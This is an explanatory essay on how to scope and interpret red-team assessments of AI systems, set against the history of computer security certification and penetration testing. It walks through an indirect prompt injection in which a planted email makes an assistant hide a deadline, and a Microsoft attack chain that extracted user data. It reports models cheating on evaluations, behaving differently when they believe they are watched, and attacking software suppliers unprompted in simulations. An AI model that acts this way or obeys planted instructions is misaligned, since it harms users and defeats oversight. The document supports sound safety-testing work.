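# Designing adversarial assessments of AI systems: scope, effort, reporting and rules

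## What an adversarial assessment can and cannot show

An adversarial assessment is a test in which the testers deliberately try to make an AI system fail, or to bring out the worst it can do, so that others can judge its risk. Developers run such tests on their own models before release. Governments, nonprofits, contractors and large groups of people competing for prizes run them too. Most people in the field call this red teaming, which strictly means acting as an attacker to find weaknesses. The term came to AI from military war games by way of computer security, and it now covers nearly any adversarial test.

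An ordinary benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model, while an adversarial tester adjusts each new attempt in response to the model's last reply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, counts this freedom to adapt as a key advantage of red teaming over benchmarks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly divides the company's work into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of models in training and in use, and adversarial auditing as a stress test.

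### Four different jobs

The most familiar kind of adversarial assessment attacks a model's safeguards, meaning the refusal training and filters that should stop it from giving harmful help. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, report results on 1,849 prompts that ask for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) gave a violating answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two stayed under 1%. These figures come from Scale AI, which published the work and sells this kind of testing. A test built on a set of prompts also resembles a benchmark, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated methods have made the two harder to tell apart.

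Capability elicitation instead aims to find out what a model can really do. Testers adjust its prompts, tools, settings or even its training until it shows that ability, and they treat safeguards as obstacles. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives the example of SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses what models can do in biology and examined OpenAI's Astra model before its release.

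Other tests measure what a model tends to do without being asked. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people's systems rely on. In such a test, the tester creates an opportunity to attack but doesn't ask for an attack, because asking would test obedience instead. The result also depends on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that evaluators are losing the ability to observe models when the models believe no one is watching.

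An attack can also target the whole product, which includes the model, its tools, its data and the software around it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email is a fake advertisement with hidden instructions. The assistant follows them, marks a message about a contract deadline as read, and leaves it out of the summary. This is indirect prompt injection, and a test of the model alone in a chat window would miss it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found that most exercises nevertheless test single models in isolation.

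A good result on one of these jobs is weak evidence about the others. A model that refuses every harmful request can still have the dangerous ability, and it can still follow instructions planted in an email. Some failures also happen without an attacker. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own testing, argues that most safety research assumes hostile intent and so overlooks the ways systems fail ordinary users by accident.

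### Finding something and finding nothing

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search shows only that this search found none. CSET makes this point about red teaming in general and adds that people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. In practice, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, testers often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or few resources, and the results depend on the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the available tools.

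A search that finds no harmful answers still provides some evidence of safety, and in the simplest case one can calculate how much. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does this for a fixed set of prompts. Suppose a tester gives a model 520 harmful requests, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and gets no harmful answer. If the prompts behave like independent draws, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful answers to prompts of that sort is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That may be enough assurance for mildly offensive text, but it may be nearly useless for help with a weapon, since a model that gives a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries would pass the same test 95% of the time.

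Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should move someone who is undecided between a model that does harm at rate p and one that does harm at half that rate. After n clean prompts, the odds shift toward the lower rate by a factor of ((1 − p/2)/(1 − p))ⁿ, which is about e^(np/2) when p is small. A harm ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many prompts to produce the same shift. The table gives Kaur's figures, with the shift converted from bits to a factor.

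| Rate p | Chance that a model with rate p passes 520 prompts | Shift in odds after 520 clean prompts | Prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 times | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1.3 times | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 1.03 times | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 times | 460,514 |

Kaur concludes from the same arithmetic that a clean result can outweigh a single failure. With 520 prompts, this happens once p is above about 0.13%, and at 1% the clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence. At 1%, however, both results are evidence for the safer model, because the riskier model should give about five harmful answers in 520 and the safer one two or three. This arithmetic concerns how often a model misbehaves. Whether it can produce a given output at all is a separate question, and there a failure still outweighs a clean result, since one reproduced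 answer is nearly conclusive and a clean run is almost no evidence.

Skilled attackers adapt each prompt to the previous reply, so their prompts aren't independent. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred such prompts has run one trial. That one trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 failed fixed prompts at a harm rate of one in a thousand. If the campaign would break both models 90% of the time, its failure is not evidence either way. To estimate how often a campaign breaks an unsafe model, testers have to try it on a model they already know to be capable of the harm, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a trial. The rate against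 a safe model is even harder to estimate.

Successes also need careful interpretation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, and for rarely checking what the same person could have done with a web search. Such a success shows that the safeguard failed, but not whether anyone became more dangerous as a result. In capability tests, a completed task is weak evidence of skill until someone has checked how the model completed it, because the model may have cheated. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

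### Examples or a number

Some assessments aim to find examples of failure. A developer wants to know what can go wrong while there is time to fix it, and one vivid, reproducible failure is enough to start on. These assessments should favour variety, with testers following hunches, sharing tricks and dropping whatever has stopped being interesting. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) similarly describes the main aim of existing practice as a comprehensive view of all the ways a system might do harm.

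Other assessments are meant to produce a number, perhaps to compare two models or to see whether a fix worked. Almost everything that helps testers find examples makes that number less reliable. To produce a sound number, testers need a definition of failure fixed in advance, a set of attack goals that represents a wider set, similar effort on each system, a record of failed attempts, and repeated runs, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A single successful attack is a valid example of a failure, but it doesn't show how often the attack works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many did not work reliably a second time.

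The public contests at the hacker conference DEF CON moved from one design toward the other. In 2023, as CSET describes it, thousands of attendees signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave, for example by giving a wrong answer to a maths problem or producing a fake credit card number. A year later, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, entrants had to find behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the developer's published description of the model, and show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce it. The change confused at least one entrant, a CSET researcher who went on to win. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recalls asking an organiser how a "flaw" differed from the "vulnerability" he knew from security work.

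A careful assessment can still measure the wrong thing. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a paper that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026 argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

### No agreed practice

CSET brought people from universities, government and industry together for a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. The participants generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, though some red teamers and researchers dispute even that. They also acknowledged that the field had no best practices for it. The workshop's most useful finding concerns red teaming and capability elicitation, terms that people often use interchangeably. If a developer announces that its red team got no useful help with a pathogen, the model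 may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but have refused to provide it during the test. In the second case, another prompt may still bring it out. For tests of safeguards, CSET suggests including a version of the model without safeguards and comparing the two.

Official definitions have not helped much. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the practice as third-party evaluation of safety and security, which would exclude most of what developers' own red teams do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming should be a collaborative inquiry into what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in use, rather than a contest to collect clever ways to break a system.

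*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) had already documented how widely these assessments vary. It used public reports to compare six early exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and the 2023 DEF CON event. Some had a narrow goal, such as national security risk, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The testers were chosen experts, crowdworkers, conference visitors or other language models. Two exercises ran for six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Experts sometimes got a version without safeguards, but crowds got only the ordinary interface. In half of the cases the public saw specific examples of failures, and one developer released its full set of 38,961 attacks.

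These differences shaped what the testers found. People short of time repeatedly returned to topics where harmful output was easy to produce and left harder topics untested. The percentage of harmful outputs in such a session would depend on the testers' habits as much as on the model. All six exercises uncovered problems, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red teaming was worth doing, but that presenting it as the answer to every safety concern verged on "security theater".

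### Why contest rules do not travel

Assessors have no standard to follow, so they may borrow the rules of a large public competition. The one that Dziemian and colleagues analysed ran for three weeks on a platform owned by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, makes a good case that such events are useful because people who adapt their attacks find things that a static test misses. The finding that participants broke every model at least once is solid.

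The success rates are more fragile because they depend on this event's rules. Attackers saw the whole conversation in advance and knew the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do. But they could insert text in only one place and had only one turn to succeed. In most scenarios they also had to hide the attack from the user well enough to score above 7 out of 10 with an automated judge, a threshold the organisers carried over from earlier contests and did not tune on the new data. Most models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability and warn against treating them as measures of security in real deployment.

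"Upper bound" is a fair description of the attackers' knowledge but too generous for their effort. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the contest ended, so the number of successful attacks found depended largely on the closing date. The results might also have been rather different without one participant, who supplied all 63 attacks in a family that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

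Other contests were designed differently. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one on the same platform with 44 scenarios and $171,800 in prizes for the number of breaks, speed and first breaks. Paying for the number of breaks encourages people to repeat what works, while paying for first breaks encourages them to try scenarios nobody has broken yet. The second DEF CON contest accepted entries only in English because its judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. That was sensible for the event but would be a poor rule for assessing a product sold worldwide. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer three-week bounty that targeted production agent harnesses, the working software around a model, instead of purpose-built scenarios.

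Feffer and colleagues ended their study with a bank of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise. Together with the problems above, it suggests the choices that any assessment has to make, whether or not there are prizes:

- what claim the result should support, and whether that takes examples or a number
- which version of the system to test, with which safeguards, tools and surrounding software
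- who the imagined attacker is, and what that attacker knows, can reach and can spend
- what counts as a success and who judges it (Oathout and colleagues advise agreeing on this before testing starts)
- who the testers are, and what they gain by finding something or by finding nothing
- how much time, computing power and access they get, and how closely they must follow instructions
- when to stop
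- what counts as one trial, and how often to repeat it
- what to compare the result with: an unguarded model, a web search, a model known to have the ability
- what the testers may touch, and whom they call when something goes wrong
- who receives the findings, who has to act on them, and how anyone will check that the fix works

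## How computing made security testing a profession

Computer security once had no agreed practice either. In the late 1960s, large organisations were moving from computers that ran one job at a time to machines that many people used at once, often from distant terminals. Defence agencies had kept the older machines in locked vaults. On a shared machine they had to rely on software to keep one user away from another's secrets, and there was no accepted way to check that it did. Over the next fifty years, governments and companies built a series of institutions to do the checking, each of which solved a problem that earlier ones had left open, though most also created a new one.

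### The Ware report and the tiger teams

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command. Most of the command's cargo and passenger flights were unclassified, but it occasionally had to fly secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to plan both kinds of flight on one computer, which people without security clearance would also use.

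A task force of government and industry experts under Willis Ware began studying the general problem in 1967. Its 1970 report for the Defense Science Board, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, became known as the Ware report. The task force concluded that existing technology could protect secrets in a closed environment, where every user had clearance and every terminal and line was physically protected, but not in the open environment the Airlift Command needed, where uncleared users worked at unprotected terminals.

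The task force also called for a technical agent to develop ways of certifying secure systems and then certify them. It warned that such a body would be hard to set up quickly, because certification was a new field. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, re-examined this part of the report to see what later schemes had lost. Under Ware's rules, the inspectors acted for the head of the agency responsible for running the computer. Certification had three parts. Design certification tested whether a product's safeguards worked. Installation certification examined the machine as an organisation had set it up, including its communication lines, its procedures and the people in charge of it. Recertification repeated some of this work as circumstances changed.

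The Ware report set out who should inspect a system and what they should examine, but it gave no method for doing so. The task force wrote that until a method existed, each system would need the judgement of a team of programmers, hardware and communications specialists, and security experts.

Some of this work fell to "tiger teams", groups of specialists who broke into a system with its owner's permission. A well-known target was Multics, a time-sharing system designed with security as a basic goal. An Air Force team that included Roger Schell and Paul Karger broke in, and reported in 1974 that nobody could certify Multics as secure, although it was much better designed than its rivals. The Air Force bought it anyway, but the test helped to decide where it could be used. It went to a centre where, according to Lipner, even the less trusted users had Secret clearance.

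Tiger teams had no reliable way to know when they had looked hard enough for flaws. *Security Test and Evaluation Tools* (Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood, 1974) called the techniques of the time primitive and described penetration testing as people reading through a system's source materials by hand to look for weaknesses. In 1972, a panel advising the Air Force had proposed that designers put all security decisions in one component, the reference monitor, which would check every attempt to reach information and protect itself from tampering. It also had to be small and simple enough for experts to analyse and test completely, so that the search for flaws could end.

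### The Orange Book

The Air Force tried to rebuild Multics around such a component, but the money ran out and it cancelled the project in 1976. Some of its senior executives had believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. By the end of the decade the Department of Defense planned to publish criteria and grade the products that computer companies already sold, instead of paying contractors to build secure systems. Lipner finds the origin of this change unclear, but notes that vendors disliked it less than having to build to government specifications. An evaluation centre opened at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981, with Schell as deputy director. Two years later the centre published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover.

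The Orange Book sorted products into seven classes in four divisions. A procurement guide from the NCSC (the evaluation centre's later name) labels the divisions minimal, discretionary, mandatory and verified protection.

| Division | Classes | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| D, minimal | D | The product does not meet the requirements of any higher class |
| C, discretionary | C1, C2 | Users decide who may see their files; C2 adds individual logins and audit records |
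| B, mandatory | B1, B2, B3 | The system enforces labels such as "Secret", whatever users want, with stricter design rules at each step |
| A, verified | A1 | The developer backs the design with formal, mathematical analysis |

Buyers could now ask for a security class instead of assembling their own team of experts, and vendors knew what to build. The NSA did the evaluations, so a vendor could not choose a lenient examiner.

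The fixed classes suited some products much better than others. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a security specialist's blog post for the book's thirtieth anniversary, calls the preset bundles of requirements well thought out but a poor fit outside their original purpose. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes explicitly concerned standalone computers. But customers were connecting theirs to networks. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 earned a C2 rating in 1995, but only for a machine with no network connection.

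*Computer Security and the U.S. Military (1997)* describes two obstacles to proving a top-class system secure. Some programs have to break the normal rules to do their job, so the proof must make exceptions for these "trusted subjects". Designers also found it impractical to remove every "covert channel", an unintended route by which one program can leak information to another, for example by varying how long a task takes. A lower rating could reassure people while giving them little information. A panellist quoted in the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) said of systems rated C2 that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't."

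Penetration testing continued under this regime as one piece of evidence among many. The Naval Research Laboratory's *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (1995) covers it in the last of ten chapters, after chapters on the security policy, the design and covert channels. By then, government and vendors had invested heavily in the Orange Book. Lipner writes that they eventually largely abandoned both the criteria and the model of security behind them.

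### The Common Criteria

In the 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries merged their separate schemes into the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999. It replaced the fixed classes with parts that people could combine. A protection profile lists the security requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall or a smart card. The vendor of a particular product writes a security target, which states what the evaluation covers and what the vendor claims the product does. A laboratory then examines the product at one of seven assurance levels. These levels describe how thorough the examination is, not how secure the product is, although the evaluation method also scores the effort an attack would take.

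A government body in each participating country licenses the laboratories, reviews their reports and grants certificates. Other member countries accept a certificate up to an agreed level, so a vendor doesn't have to repeat the whole process in every market. The new scheme could also cover far more than military computers. Murdoch and colleagues list cash machines, identification schemes for rubbish bins, and devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars.

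They criticise the change in who hires the examiner. Under the Common Criteria, and also under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic equipment, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, so it has a reason to pick one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Ross Anderson had long made the same complaint in his textbook *Security Engineering*. The threat of losing a licence should keep laboratories honest, but in 2012 he and his co-authors knew of no laboratory that had lost one, and the more careful laboratories complained of losing business. Vendors also had a large say in the scope. Because certification is expensive, they often submitted only part of a system, and economic pressure favours the most convenient part.

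One of their examples is the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers typed the PIN for their bank card. The protection profile for such terminals required them to resist having a PIN-recording device added. A criminal could defeat the i3300 just by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. A compartment at the back had room to hide the recording device. Criminals were making similar attacks on this terminal before the researchers published theirs.

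The terminal was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Murdoch and colleagues asked which laboratory had done the work, but they could not find out or obtain the report. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government certification body had taken part. The trade association for UK banks ran its own scheme and described approved devices as "evaluated" rather than "certified", a distinction that vendors ignored. Since nobody could name the laboratory, the threat of losing its licence was no deterrent.

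The other example, the IBM 4758, did have a genuine certificate, at the highest level of FIPS 140. Banks used it to store cryptographic keys, and anyone who tried to open it had to get past tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the evaluation did not cover the banking software that controlled what users could do with the keys.

That software allowed users to export a strong 112-bit key only if the device first encrypted it under another 112-bit key. The device also supported older 56-bit keys, which an attacker could find by trying every possibility. A 112-bit key consisted of two 56-bit halves, and the software did not bind the halves together. The attack followed from these facts:

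1. The attacker asked the device for two ordinary 56-bit keys and worked out both by brute force, which took two days in 2001.
2. The attacker joined them as the two halves of a new 112-bit key, which the device treated as strong.
3. The attacker told the device to export its other keys under this one.
4. Since the attacker knew both halves, every exported key was readable.

The tamper protection did not affect any of these steps. The certificate described the hardware accurately, but the banks cared about whether their keys were safe.

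The system does have protections, as Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge: a government body makes the final decision, laboratories need a licence, and certification reports are public under the official schemes. The authors also accept that there were good economic reasons to move from a single government examiner to a market of laboratories. Their two cases are weaker evidence against the Common Criteria than they first appear, because the i3300 never went through the last step and the IBM device was certified under a different standard.

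This addresses the criticism that laboratories were lax better than the criticism about scope, because an honest laboratory with a valid licence would still have examined the wrong part of the IBM device. The Common Criteria countries have since moved toward simpler requirements for each type of product and more predictable tests. These changes leave the vendor and the laboratory less discretion, but they also make the evaluation more like a checklist.

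Murdoch and colleagues were particularly concerned about people who depend on a certificate but don't arrange it. When customers disputed a card payment, banks offered certification as evidence that their systems were sound, but often withheld the report. Ware's rules had assumed that one agency would both commission the inspection and answer for the system, but in the payments industry the cost of a poor evaluation often fell on customers who could not read it.

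### Penetration testing as a trade

None of these certificates showed whether a bank's or ministry's own network, as its staff had set it up, would withstand an attack. This was roughly the question behind Ware's installation certification, and commercial penetration testing developed to answer it. Buyers then had trouble telling a careful test from an automated scan presented as one.

Published methods gave people something to compare a security test with. The Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM), which first appeared in the early 2000s, was meant to turn test results into a measurement of how exposed an organisation was. SP 800-115, a technical guide published by the US standards agency NIST in 2008, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers return to discovery whenever an attack gives them new access. The Penetration Testing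 Execution Standard (PTES), written by practitioners, covers more of the work before and after the attack. Testers first agree terms with the client, gather intelligence and model the threat. After breaking in, they establish what the access is worth to an attacker before they write the report.

Accreditation followed because a published method doesn't make its user competent. The UK government's CHECK scheme approves companies to test public bodies and critical infrastructure, and requires their team leaders to pass practical exams. CREST, a nonprofit that began in the UK, accredits companies and examines individual testers for the wider market.

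Even a skilled tester could receive a useless brief, because the client paying for the test can rule out the oldest and most fragile systems or warn its staff that a test is coming. The Bank of England addressed this in 2014 with CBEST, a scheme for testing important financial firms. One company studies who would want to attack the firm and how they work. A team of testers then imitates those attackers against the live systems behind the firm's most important services, while only a handful of the firm's employees know about the test. The regulator helps set the scope and sees the results and the plan for fixing the weaknesses found. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018 so that authorities in different countries could run comparable tests and accept each other's results. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms selected by regulators to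 undergo such tests, normally at least every three years.

Of these arrangements, CBEST and TIBER-EU come closest to testing what a real attacker would do to a real organisation. The tests are expensive and take months, few companies are qualified to run them, and the findings stay confidential. The firm being tested still pays, but it no longer decides alone what the testers may look at.

### What the two literatures cover

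AI red teams have adopted the vocabulary of security testing more readily than its procedures. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. Several of the same researchers at Carnegie Mellon University conducted that review and recorded which stages of a test each paper reported.

None of the AI papers reported any of these stages:

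- pre-engagement, in which the testers and the system's owner agree on goals, limits and legal terms
- scanning, in which the testers map the machines and services they can reach
- vulnerability analysis, in which they work out which weaknesses an attacker could use
- exploitation of conventional software

All 99 AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the 69 cyber papers did. In *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), the Software Engineering Institute, the Carnegie Mellon centre where several of the reviewers work, summarises the shortcomings on the AI side as a narrow focus on the model instead of the system and a weak connection to real-world harm. In its summary of the review, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, the AI security company Adversa AI counts 93 AI papers that used only direct prompt attacks and eight that reported responsible disclosure.

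These counts probably exaggerate the difference in practice. Many AI papers present a new attack that the researchers tried on a model they chose themselves. They had no client, so they had no terms to agree and nothing to report under pre-engagement. The complete split over AI components may also partly reflect how the reviewers sorted the papers, since a paper about an attack on a model is likely to count as AI red teaming whoever wrote it. Working teams can be less divided. Google says its AI red team regularly works with its traditional one, for instance when an attack on an AI system first requires access to the company's internal network.

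The lack of vulnerability analysis is harder to justify, because a researcher without a client can still ask which weaknesses matter. Sinha and colleagues repeat the complaint that researchers who study jailbreaks, which get a model to break its content rules, pursue small gains in success rates without defining the attacker. A cyber red team would start by profiling a likely attacker's goals, resources and habits, then spend its limited time on the weaknesses this attacker would probably use.

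### Whether AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming

Sinha and colleagues want the two communities to merge, with AI red teaming as a specialised form of cyber red teaming. Their main reason is that attackers look for the easiest way in, whether through a model or through ordinary software. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination, as happened with the IBM 4758 long before chatbots. Designers can also build a secure system from insecure components if they put the right controls around them. A team that tests only the model will miss both effects.

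They also argue that extending the institutions of cyber red teaming should be quicker and cheaper than building new ones. Cyber red teams already have written rules of engagement, ways to model attackers, procedures for disclosing flaws, and well-maintained collections of tools such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, while AI red teams mostly have research code that nobody maintains. Cyber red teaming has also already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected devices. As an example of poor coordination, they describe a technique for extracting training data from language models. The researchers who found it told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

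CISA takes a similar position, arguing that AI systems are software, so testing AI must be part of testing software. The premise is true, but it doesn't follow that software testers' existing methods are enough.

The argument for merging is persuasive for attacks on a whole product. Someone who tests an email assistant needs to know about mail servers and access permissions as well as prompts. The argument works less well for capability elicitation. A team testing a model's knowledge of pathogens is not imitating a break-in, and an experienced virologist may be more useful to it than an experienced hacker.

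According to Sinha and colleagues, opponents of a merger believe that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software. These opponents want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws and separate bounty programmes with their own rules. They also worry that following the cybersecurity model would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities of AI systems are not fundamentally different, even if the systems are. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, which describes AI failures as unpredictable, difficult to explain and often impossible to patch.

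Unpredictability is the easiest of these differences to deal with. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* calls generative AI inherently more dynamic than other software, and so harder to defend. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, suggest repeated runs, and Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised tests under varied conditions. Cyber red teams can learn these methods but have less practice with them, because a penetration test usually produces a list of weaknesses rather than a success rate. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* reports that some experts think prompt attacks are more like software stress testing than cyber red teaming. If so, AI red teams may have as much to learn from software reliability testers as from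 penetration testers.

Flaws that can't be patched are a more serious problem. A typical software flaw can be fixed with a small change to the code. But researchers have known for over a decade that tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and they have made little progress on preventing this. Sinha and colleagues argue that computing has lived with unpatchable flaws too. Spectre is a class of weaknesses in modern processors with no general fix, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In such cases the industry blocks the attacks it knows about, makes new ones harder to carry out, and adds more layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI testers do the same, and that they record each unpatchable flaw as a class and list specific attacks under it.

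The comparison is fair, although flaws with no fix are common in AI and an exception in computing. The lack of a fix also changes what someone reporting a flaw can ask for. A disclosure deadline normally gives the owner time to prepare a fix, but a flaw in an AI model may not have one. If the developer has released the model's parameters, it can't recall the copies either.

The most promising response resembles the reference monitor of 1972. Nobody can analyse a large language model completely, but engineers can put a small piece of ordinary software between the model and anything important. If an email assistant cannot delete a message until its user confirms, that rule holds even when the model follows a planted instruction. Sinha and colleagues similarly favour designs that do not depend on a perfectly secure model. This approach offers much less protection when the text itself is harmful,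 such as instructions for making a weapon.

Cyber red teams also have little experience with an attacker that is part of the product. Sinha and colleagues compare a misaligned model, which pursues aims its developers did not intend, to a disloyal employee, a threat security teams do know how to study. In 2025 they judged that misaligned systems posed very little risk so far, or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. AISI has since found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers in simulations without being asked. Those scenarios were also artificial, but the finding is a reason to give this threat more attention in a test than Sinha and colleagues did.

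Social harms fit the cybersecurity model worst. A traditional red team focuses mainly on damage to the system's owner, such as lost money or reputation, but a chatbot can worsen a user's mental illness or help someone hurt strangers without the owner losing anything. Sinha and colleagues propose adding psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists to the team when the test covers such risks, and offering support to testers who have to read disturbing material. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, which also builds on cybersecurity, recommends mixed teams that can study how technical and social factors interact.

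Adding experts improves the team, but it doesn't settle what counts as a failure. If a penetration tester gains control of a server without permission, the client will rarely argue that this was acceptable. CSET describes judging whether a language model has failed as deeply subjective, and reports that judges at the second DEF CON contest spent the whole weekend assessing submissions by hand. If the developer alone defines failure, the people whom the model might harm have no say in it. Bank customers were in much the same position with the card terminals, and security testing did little to protect them even though it was already a profession by then.

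## Setting the scope: the claim, the system and the attacker

The certificate for the IBM 4758 did not cover the software that controlled the banks' keys. Exclusions like this belong in the scope, a short document that the testers and whoever commissions them agree on before work starts. It should state the claim the test is meant to support, the exact system under test, the harms to look for, the attacker to imitate, and what the test leaves out. It helps to settle these in that order, because if the claim is vague, every later choice is arbitrary.

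### The claim

Most assessments inform a decision, such as whether to release a model or let an assistant spend money. The people making that decision should say in advance which result would change their minds, because they don't need the test if none would.

A good claim to test names the system, the attacker, the harm and the effort. An example is "A stranger who can email a user for two weeks cannot get this version of the assistant to forward the user's private messages." "The assistant is safe" is a poor claim to test because no amount of searching can prove it. Testers who need a number can restate the claim as a probability, but they have to agree on the plain version first.

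Microsoft's red team starts with the damage that could occur in the real world and then traces the ways an attacker could cause it, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* advises other teams to do the same. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on those products. It describes each attack under the same five headings: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. These headings are also useful for setting a scope, because even a clever jailbreak probably doesn't deserve much of the testers' time if it has no impact to list.

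### The system

The scope should identify the model's version and settings, its system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede every conversation), its safeguards, its tools, any information saved from earlier sessions, and the software around it. If any of these changes, earlier test results may no longer apply.

Testing a model on its own misses many of the serious weaknesses in a product. Microsoft tested a product that used generative AI to process videos and relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling program. An attacker could upload a specially made video file that caused the service to send requests to internal resources, and could then gain greater privileges. This type of flaw was well known and was not in the model, so someone testing the model in a chat window would never have found it. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment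 without network access.

In another operation, the model was one link in a longer chain:

1. The testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data and used them to discover the names of the application's internal functions.
2. They planted instructions in material that the application would read, which made it write a script that called those functions.
3. They ran the script and extracted private user data.

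A bare model has no internal functions to discover and no user data to steal.

A test of the bare model can also exaggerate the risk, since a product's filters may block an attack that works on the model alone. The consequences of a failure depend on how the model is used. Microsoft's team points out that the same model could help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a mistake could do far more damage.

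Tests of bare models are still necessary. A developer that sells one model to thousands of companies cannot test everything they build with it, and whether a model contains the information needed to make a weapon is a question about the model itself. But a company that builds an assistant on that model cannot use the developer's results as evidence about its own product.

### The harms

A list of harms should include some that happen without an attacker. Microsoft's team considers a harmful answer probably worse when an ordinary user receives it than when a jailbreaker does. The team has therefore posed as users who were grieving or thinking about self-harm. It also tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts that specified no gender, such as "a secretary" and "a boss". The testers ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand.

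Harms like these are hard to define. For tests involving distressed users, Microsoft is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky answers, and sort the possible harm to the user by severity. Testers could use this format in any scope to define a harm that people might otherwise argue about after the test.

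People in the field disagree about how many harms a test should cover. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues for a very wide scope. It divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and recommends involving red teams in all of them. At the first stage, red teams would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. They would also look for slower effects, such as changes in users' behavior or in people's jobs. Since different groups experience different failures, the paper recommends that those groups help decide what counts as harm.

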